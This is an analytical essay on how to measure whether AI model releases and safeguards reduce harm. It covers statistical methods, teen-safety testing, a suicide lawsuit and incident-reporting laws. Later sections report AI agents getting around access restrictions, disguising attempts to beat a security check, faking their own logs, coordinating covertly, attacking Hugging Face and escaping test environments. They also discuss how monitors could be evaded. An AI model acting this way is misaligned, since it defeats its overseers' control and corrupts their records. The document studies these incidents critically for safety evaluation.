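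A fixed set of simulated users can also become too familiar to new models, because developers may train them on the published conversations. Testers who attack safeguards, as the UK AI Security Institute does across successive releases, face a related problem, because the developer may have already fixed the weaknesses that earlier attacks exploited. These testers can let the attacks change and keep effort constant by allowing the same number of hours for each release. But attackers become more skilled with practice and may have better tools by the next release. Having the same team attack the old and new releases in the same week, in random order, would remove most of the difference in skill and tools.

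### ChatGPT for Teens

Testing the app itself includes all its safeguards, but the tester may not know whether they are switched on. Common Sense Media, a group that rates media and technology for families, had researchers pose as teenagers and test more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), the chatbot refused sexual role play, but some other protections failed or got worse after the launch. Conversations of up to an hour about suicide or self-harm rarely triggered an alert to the parents' accounts.

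According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI said that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls became active, because linking accounts can take hours. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough, but none of them produced timely alerts. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had produced any notifications.

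If OpenAI is right, many of the testers used a different version from the one established teenage users have. A repeat test could randomly assign new accounts to wait a day or a month before the conversation. If only the accounts that waited a month triggered alerts, the safeguard would be taking too long to start working or to recognize risk. Either delay would leave families unprotected when a child first opens an account, so the original test remains relevant even if its timing explains the failures.

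### When better detection changes the count

All these tests start with conversations that the tester chose. In real use, a developer first has to find the relevant conversations, so its count depends on how well it finds them.

Suppose harm falls from 10 to 8 cases per 100,000 conversations, while the developer's detector improves from catching half of the cases to catching 90%. The recorded rate rises from 5 to 7.2, an increase of 44%, even though harm has fallen by 20%.

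False alarms can have the opposite effect. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about one in 10,000 messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector catches every such message and also flags one in 1,000 of the others, it produces about eleven flags per 10,000 messages, ten of them false. Halving the false alarms would cut flags by nearly half, even if just as many messages showed these signs.

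Better detection can also change which conversations count as difficult. Suppose a model answers badly in 20% of 1,000 severe cases. A new detector adds 1,000 milder cases, in which the model answers badly 4% of the time. The overall rate of bad answers drops from 20% to 12%, although the model hasn't changed.

With the GPT-5 update, new tests revealed more failures while the product improved. When OpenAI launched the August version, it had no tests for emotional reliance or for signs of psychosis and mania. It later ran the new tests on that version and found failures in 49% of the difficult cases for emotional reliance and 73% of those for psychosis and mania. OpenAI found these failures because it had begun to measure them, not because the August version had become worse, and by then it had a model that did better.

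New laws can have a similar effect. California's Adam's Law, which takes effect in July 2027, sets requirements for parental alerts and crisis referrals. The number of alerts will probably rise once companies comply, even if the number of teenagers in danger does not. As with a change of graders, a developer could run the new detector on a saved sample from before the change, but this helps only if the sample includes conversations the old detector missed.

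### Breaks in a trend

A developer with many measurements before and after a change can use an *interrupted time series*. It estimates the trend before the change, extends it, and checks whether the later measurements depart from it. In its simplest form,

rate in week *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *after*

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the trend, *c* is the estimated effect of the change, and *after* is 0 before the change and 1 afterward. A fuller model also lets the trend differ after the change.

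Suppose the harm rate falls by one each week, from 40 to 31 over ten weeks. A release follows, and over the next ten weeks the rate falls from 28 to 19. The average rate was 35.5 before the release and 23.5 after it, so simply comparing the averages would suggest that the release reduced the rate by 12. But if the old trend had continued, the later average would have been 25.5, so the release accounts for a reduction of only 2.

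The method can separate a sudden change from gradual ones, such as a slow shift in who uses the product. It can't separate changes that happen together, so for most launches it measures the combined effect of the model, its safeguards and any news that breaks at the same time. It also needs a long series of measurements, and a version that lasts nineteen days provides fewer than three weekly ones. Daily figures provide more, but neighboring days resemble each other, so they add less information than the same number of independent measurements would.

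A safeguard introduced between model launches is easier to study. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognize a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time. If the model stayed the same for several weeks before and after the summaries were introduced, a sudden change in harm would be evidence about their effect. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries, but this finding is about whether the summaries make ordinary use worse, not how much harm they prevent.

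The same reasoning applies within one conversation. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of their conversations where a break reminder appeared. This doesn't show that the reminders caused them to stop, because many of those chats would have ended anyway. If 40% of equally long chats without a reminder stopped within five minutes, the reminder would have changed the outcome in fewer than one conversation in ten.

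### Natural experiments

In a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researcher's control divides people or periods in a way that resembles random assignment. The effects it can isolate depend on what the event changes.

An outage cuts off all users of a chatbot for a few hours, usually for reasons unrelated to their behavior. Comparing those hours with the same hours in other weeks can show the short-term effect of access to the product. It can't show whether a new model or a new safeguard made the product safer, because the outage removes both at once. It also misses harms that take longer than the outage to subside.

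A national ban lasts longer, and neighboring countries can serve as a concurrent control. The comparison still measures only the effect of access to the product as a whole. People can get around a ban or switch to a rival, and a government may have imposed it after alarming news that itself changed people's behavior. The comparison removes the effect of that news only if it also reached the neighboring countries and people there reacted similarly.

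The retirement of GPT-4o comes closer to isolating the effect of changing models. Its remaining users had to switch, while many other ChatGPT users kept the model they already had, so a researcher could compare how harm changed in the two groups. But the people who had stayed with GPT-4o were probably unusual, and some may have been strongly attached to it. Their reaction to losing it would be hard to separate from the effect of its replacement. Anyone who left ChatGPT altogether would also disappear from the data, and measured harm in ChatGPT could fall even if that person got worse advice elsewhere.

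OpenAI's message-by-message routing could allow another comparison. If the router sends a message to a different model when its estimated risk exceeds a threshold, messages just below and just above the threshold should be nearly alike. A difference in outcomes between the two groups would then estimate the effect of switching models, as long as no other safeguard switches on at the same threshold. The result would apply to borderline messages and might not hold for the most dangerous ones.

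Comparing two versions in use at the same time is fair only if similar people use both. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol but kept July's version, under the same name, in its coding product, Codex. Programmers using Codex want very different things than people who ask ChatGPT about their health do.

### Harms too rare to observe

A catastrophic or fatal outcome may never appear in the conversations that a developer inspects. Seeing none still puts a limit on how common the harm can be. If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would leave at least a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies

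(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a developer inspects *n* conversations and finds no cases of a harm, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the harm's rate is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To show at this confidence level that a harm occurs in no more than one in 10 million conversations, a developer has to inspect about 30 million conversations with one version and find no cases.

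A large company has enough conversations, but inspecting them is difficult. Reading 30 million conversations at one minute each would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people. An automated grader that wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 would leave only 3,000 for people to read. But if the grader missed half of the real cases, the developer would need 60 million conversations instead of 30 million. That miss rate is hard to estimate if nobody has ever seen a real case.

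The rule also assumes that the inspected conversations represent the ones the developer cares about. Thirty million requests for recipes provide almost no evidence about what a skilled attacker could do with a week on the system. Even a valid limit may not be very reassuring for a popular product. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends. If each had only one conversation a week, a rate of one harm per 10 million conversations would still mean more than 90 harms a week.

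### Why a new version resets the count

Suppose a developer inspects 3 million conversations with each of ten successive versions and finds no harm. It might pool all 30 million conversations and claim an upper limit of one harm in 10 million. That limit applies to the average rate across the ten versions. If the first nine were perfectly safe and the tenth caused harm once in a million conversations, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no harm. The tenth version's conversations alone support a limit of one in a million, which is ten times the pooled limit.

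The developer can use the pooled limit for the latest version if it assumes that no version was worse than the one before. If *p*₁₀ is the latest rate and every earlier rate was at least as high, then

chance of seeing no harm in all *N* conversations ≤ (1 − *p*₁₀)ᴺ

and 3/*N* is a valid limit for *p*₁₀. The assumption does most of the work. It's reasonable when a developer corrects one known fault and leaves everything else alone, though repairs can introduce new faults. It's much less reasonable when the new model can do things that the old one couldn't.

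Researchers in software reliability, including Littlewood, Strigini, Bishop and Povyakalo, have studied how far a record of safe operation supports confidence in the future. One way to handle a change of version is to give the "no worse" assumption its own probability. If *x* is the highest acceptable rate of harm, then

P(new rate > *x*) ≤ P(old rate > *x*) + P(new version is worse)

Suppose a developer is 95% sure that the old version met the limit and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. By this argument, it can be only 85% sure that the new version meets the limit. More data on the old version could raise that to at most 90%, because the remaining doubt is about the change. The doubt also grows with each further change, so if ten changes each have an independent 90% chance of making nothing worse, the chance that all ten make nothing worse is 35%.

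Evidence from the new version reduces the doubt about its safety, but how quickly depends on how much worse it might be. In a simplified case, a safe version causes one harm in 10 million conversations, and the developer starts with a 10% suspicion that the new version is worse. If "worse" means ten times the safe rate, 3 million conversations without harm reduce the suspicion to under 1%. If it means twice the safe rate, the same 3 million conversations reduce the suspicion only to about 8%. Early use can therefore rule out a large increase in harm, but a doubling of a very rare harm may go unnoticed for as long as the version is in use.

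### Software that drives cars

Driving software has the same problem, although crashes are easier to count than harms from a chatbot. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars cause no more than one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, it needs 300 million miles without a death. If the fleet covers 10 million miles a week, that takes 30 weeks.

Suppose the company updates its software every six weeks and each version covers 60 million miles. Even without a death, that distance can only support an upper limit of five deaths per 100 million miles. After five such versions, the company can report 300 million miles without a death, but this total establishes the desired limit for the current version only if none of the updates increased the risk. If the company has meanwhile moved from motorways into crowded cities, the early miles were also driven on easier roads.

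After a recall, the company wants to show that the new version is better. Tesla recalled Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in 2023, and the US road safety regulator later opened an inquiry into whether the update meant to fix it had worked. An update that prevents half of all crashes still leaves the other half, so further crashes don't prove that it failed. A drop in crashes could also come from drivers using the system less after hearing about the recall.

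Small crash counts make a change in the harm rate harder to detect. If a fleet has ten relevant crashes in the year before an update and six in the year after it, over the same number of miles, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 45% of the time. A staggered rollout would allow a better comparison for a short time, as long as the analysis still counts drivers who turn the warnings off in the group that received the update.

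## Single incidents and the fixes that follow them

When a harm is too rare for a developer to estimate its rate, the developer may have only one case to learn from. It can often reconstruct that case in much more detail than a rate would provide. But knowing what caused one harm can be a poor guide to how often that kind of system causes harm, and vice versa.

### One harm and the general pattern

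Asking whether a certain version of a chatbot caused a certain person's death is different from asking whether chatbots of that kind cause deaths. The first question, which lawyers in cases about toxic chemicals call *specific causation*, is about one event, while the second, which they call *general causation*, is about a rate.

Suppose that in some group of a million people, 10 would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot, and 15 die with one. If the chatbot never prevents a death, it caused 5 of the 15, so there is a one-third chance that it caused any given one. If *R* is the rate with the chatbot divided by the rate without it, that chance is

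(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

which passes 50% only if the rate more than doubles.

A chatbot may also save some people and harm others. If it prevents 4 of the original 10 deaths and causes 9 new ones, there are still 15 deaths, but it caused 60% of them. If it prevents 5 and causes 5, the rate doesn't change, but it caused half of the deaths. So a developer could be right that its chatbot doesn't raise the suicide rate, and a family could also be right that the chatbot caused a death.

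### What an incident record needs

To find out whether a version caused a harm, an investigator has to know the exact model, system prompt, and safeguard settings the person was using, and anything the product had stored about that person. The investigator also needs the full log, including any tool calls and reasoning, and a working copy of that version.

An investigator with a running copy of the system can change one thing at a time. Suppose a chatbot gave dangerous advice late in a long conversation, a week after its developer had switched off a classifier. Because the chatbot's answers vary, the investigator gives the same conversation to the same version 1,000 times, and gets dangerous advice 300 times. With the classifier back on, the number drops to 20. If the classifier only ever blocks dangerous answers, it would have had about a 93% chance of blocking the one the person received.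 These runs still don't show what the person would have done without the advice.

If the developer has retired the model, the investigator has to use a successor, which may answer differently. Missing version data is just as bad, because the investigator doesn't know which configuration to run. A user who saves a conversation often knows only the product's name, and ten different releases were named "deepseek-chat". According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, and don't systematically record what an investigator needs to identify causes.

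The developer usually has the best records, but the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason not to look at them too closely. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects this threat to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Ramakrishnan lists *Raine v. OpenAI* among the first major group of lawsuits over harm from general-purpose models. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was running on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

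The parents' complaint relies largely on the logs. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and drew him away from people who could have helped, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. Their amended complaint, from October 2025, adds a before-and-after comparison. They allege that OpenAI relaxed its self-harm rules in February 2025, and that their son went from a few dozen messages a day in January to about 300 a day in April.

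OpenAI drew on the same logs in its answer to the court in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. It also said that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had violated the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

The two sides rely on different counterfactuals. The parents compare what happened with what would have happened over the same months if the chatbot had stepped in. OpenAI's point about his earlier suicidal thoughts concerns what might have happened with no chatbot at all. Both sides could be right. Even if he would have died without a chatbot, one that ended the conversations or alerted his parents might have saved him. The case would then depend on how much OpenAI owed him, which can't be determined from the logs.

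The comparison between January and April doesn't rule out that he wrote more because his condition was getting worse for other reasons. An investigator could test whether the new rules changed the answers by replaying his conversations through the versions from before and after February. That would require working copies of both, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The sycophantic update of April 25, 2025, was also called GPT-4o, but it came two weeks after his death, so it can't have contributed.

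In a civil case, a California jury asks whether the defendant's conduct was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the harm, even if there were other factors. Ramakrishnan would also let plaintiffs reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. This would help families who can't find out what a developer did to its safeguards, but they would still have to prove that the model's behavior caused the harm.

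### Four repairs to a long-running model

OpenAI could more easily find causes when its staff had trouble with the model for long-running tasks, because it had the logs and could still run the model. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI describes two of the incidents that led it to pause access.

In one incident, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal channel. The model was working on a public contest whose instructions told entrants to publish their results on the code-sharing site GitHub, and it followed those instructions instead. It spent about an hour getting around the restrictions meant to keep it off outside sites. Earlier models had given up at that point. In the other incident, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security check stopped it,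 the model disguised its next attempt, and wrote in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing so to get past the check.

OpenAI then added new tests, further alignment training, a monitor for whole tasks, and better user controls. Part of the training taught the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, which it had been bad at. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

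To check the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, when it published its account on July 20, 2026, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

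The new tests could only help indirectly, by guiding the training. The other three changes, which were the retraining, the monitor and the user controls, could have reduced harm directly, but OpenAI's staff used the model only with none of these three or with all of them.

The replay provides some evidence for the monitor, because the new safeguards detect more misbehavior on tasks like the ones that went wrong. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks there were or what share of actions the safeguards caught. The replay would be weaker evidence for the retraining, because OpenAI chose tasks in which the model had already misbehaved, and regression to the mean would make even an unchanged model look better the second time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not repeat an action in a replay, because its behavior varies and because the reconstruction is imperfect.

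The severity ratings may also depend partly on luck. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the machine was already stuck and the command never ran.

OpenAI could have separated the main effects without putting anyone at risk. It could have run the new monitor over the old model's recorded tasks to measure how much the monitor catches by itself. It could also have run the original and retrained models on the same tasks in a sealed environment to measure how much the retraining helped. Testing the user controls requires real users, so OpenAI could have given the controls to a random half of its staff, as in a factorial rollout.

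A few weeks without a serious circumvention add little to this. If serious circumventions used to happen once every four weeks on average, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in the next four weeks even if none of the repairs worked. OpenAI also kept adjusting the safeguards during that time to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so those weeks cover more than one version. The record would also look clean if the model had learned to evade the monitor.

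### What the episode says about iterative deployment

OpenAI counts the episode in favor of iterative deployment because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, and because limited access let it fix the model before more people used it. This is a good argument for limited, closely watched use before a wider release, but a weaker one for releasing models to the public, where a developer has many more users to watch and can't undo what they have already done.

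Even the limited trial had effects that couldn't be reversed. OpenAI quickly closed the model's public contest entry, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later records cite it. One entry came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leak was harmless, but a leak of something dangerous would have been just as hard to undo.

A critic could also argue that OpenAI should have found these failures with longer tests in a sealed environment. OpenAI explains that its evaluations suited models that work for shorter periods. If so, van de Poel's condition that there be no other reasonable way to learn this is only partly met. Longer tests would probably have revealed the model's persistence, though perhaps not the conflict between OpenAI's instructions and the contest's.

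OpenAI also has to spread what it learned throughout the company. On the day it published this account, its investigators linked another group of its agents to an attack on an outside company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attacking agents were mostly looking for clues about how they would be scored.

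OpenAI had already tried to fix part of the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been leaving each other messages through an internal service for installing software since May. In early July, their activity brought the service down. The security team blocked one route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then resumed its evaluations. By July 8, agents had found new ways onto the internet and built a new message board.

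In this case, we can tell without a control group that the repair didn't stop the behavior. It may still have worked as the security team intended, since the agents had to find other routes. But the team had treated the outage as a security fault, and its leaders didn't know that agents were talking to each other, although another team at OpenAI had seen signs of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

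There is fairly good evidence that unsolved tasks drove the agents' behavior. Before the attack, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents worked on both kinds of task over the same period, so a change in the models or the setting can't explain the difference. METR explains that many ExploitGym tasks are accidentally impossible, and that an agent with an impossible task searches widely for ways to cheat.

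METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing how dangerous the two models are also requires knowing how many agents ran on each and for how long. If OpenAI had started 19 times as many agents with the research model, agents from either model would have been equally likely to join.

### What METR could and couldn't establish

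Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Outsiders usually get a far poorer record, and this one was enough to establish what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down.

The record still had gaps. METR estimates that its transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contain results the agents faked, apparently as small experiments in tampering with their own logs. METR had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and couldn't rule out that Sol's analysis was misleading in places.

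METR also couldn't run the research model. OpenAI (2026) reported in a July 28 update that it had deactivated the model, encrypted it and closed it to researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that METR couldn't test whether the same model would still attack anyone if it had solvable tasks or no message board. The investigation's agreed scope also excluded how the behavior arose in training, how to correct it, and how well the safeguards worked.

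In its own tests after the attack, OpenAI found that giving models ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software made them less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym, by a factor of up to 100 or more. The effect is so large that the missing protections probably mattered. But OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it may not have been the main one, which OpenAI had closed to its researchers.

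OpenAI also reports that its current monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The monitors weren't running on these evaluations in July. The result is less convincing because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the attack to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behavior. A fairer test would use an incident that nobody had studied while improving the monitors. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had not acted on what they saw in May.

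### The August pause and the September escape

After the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training had resumed by August 18, while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

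Meanwhile, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted internet access, and began training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unfamiliar agents. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. For the most severe alerts, it now expected staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

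On September 20, another research model got limited internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training again and had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. They succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes. OpenAI fixed these, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* uses OpenAI's figure of 11 days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts only five, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). OpenAI counts from September 20, the day of the incident, while Bonta seems to count from the announcement on September 25.

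Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports his allegation that OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. No court has tested the allegation. According to Inc. Russia (2026), OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says every major developer faces such risks.

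### Four explanations for the recurrence

An agent escaped again less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run. There are at least four possible explanations, and each calls for different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The August fixes were too weak | Test the same escape methods against the controls from before and after August |
| The new model was more inclined to escape | Run the July and September models on the same tasks in the same sealed environment |
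| More agents were running, or running for longer | Divide the number of escapes by the hours that agents spent working with tools |
| OpenAI was watching more closely | Run one monitor over saved logs from both periods, and date each escape by when it happened |

Closer watching probably explains much of the growth in the number of known incidents. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) covers a September disclosure that came from a continuing review of the agents' internet use. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the incidents it disclosed in October as critical but discovered them only months after they happened. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his investigators of more than 80 incidents and had made 27 public. A plot of incidents by date of disclosure would show a surge in the autumn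 even if agents had been escaping less often since August. But while closer watching can explain why OpenAI noticed the September escape, it can't explain why an escape happened after the August fixes.

The hours of work could matter too, since the number of escapes can rise while the rate per hour falls. OpenAI hasn't published those hours, so outsiders can't calculate a rate for either period.

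A change in the model is also plausible. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication and attempts to probe the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the July model. A model's tendency to escape can therefore change within a single training run, before the model is released. To find out when it changed, an investigator would need copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

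The fixes were incomplete in any case. A more determined model may try harder to escape, but OpenAI had built the August controls to contain determined models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the September escape to a configuration error, and OpenAI's own agents then found more ways to escape. OpenAI had asked those agents to try, so their success is weak evidence of how often a model would try unprompted.

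The September incident also allows a rough check of each part of the response. The isolation failed. Detection seems to have been much faster than in July, when OpenAI took 11 days to notice that agents had regained internet access. Shutting down the run was slow if Bonta's account is correct, since two hours is four times the limit OpenAI had set for its most severe alerts. A single incident can show that a safeguard can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

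The October repairs raise the same difficulty as the August ones, because OpenAI again made several at once. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood had found new weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If agents can evade the monitor, a fall in recorded escapes may mean only that the agents have become better at hiding.

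### What the reporting rules require

Governments now require reports of some incidents, but they require few of the details an investigator needs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but not the model's version or safeguard settings.

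The law also covers few incidents. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. So does deception that a model uses to get around its developer's controls, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and points to a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face does not obviously meet either condition. The law would not normally cover a single death like Adam Raine's.

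New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The version legislators first passed in 2025 required much the same contents: the date, the reasons, and a short, plain description.

The European Union asks for more through its AI Act, which requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which can include a single death. The accompanying code of practice sets a deadline of ten days for a death and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must identify the model, the chain of events and the root cause, including any failure of their safeguards, and keep the records for at least five years. These requirements come closest to what an investigator needs, but a model's name doesn't identify its system prompt or the thresholds of its classifiers. While the code was still in draft, *Incident Analysis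 for AI Agents* pointed out that the EU had not explained how to carry out a root cause analysis or what information to base it on.

A short addition to each of these rules would help considerably. A developer could report a code that identifies the exact version and promise to keep that version working until the investigation ends.

### Keeping retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and nobody can run the model again without them. But to reproduce what a user experienced in a given week, Anthropic would also have to keep that week's system prompts, classifiers and serving software. The commitment also doesn't give outside investigators access to the weights.

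The research model behind the Hugging Face attack shows why a developer may not want to keep a dangerous model available. But encrypting a model doesn't destroy it, so OpenAI could still let investigators run this one in a sealed environment.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot program that will give four outside groups, including METR and Transluce, access to experimental models, intermediate versions, training data and monitoring systems. An investigator would need the intermediate versions to trace how a tendency to escape develops in training. However, Inc. Russia reports that one of the groups, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Since nobody can know in advance which model will cause the next incident, the agreed access may not cover it.
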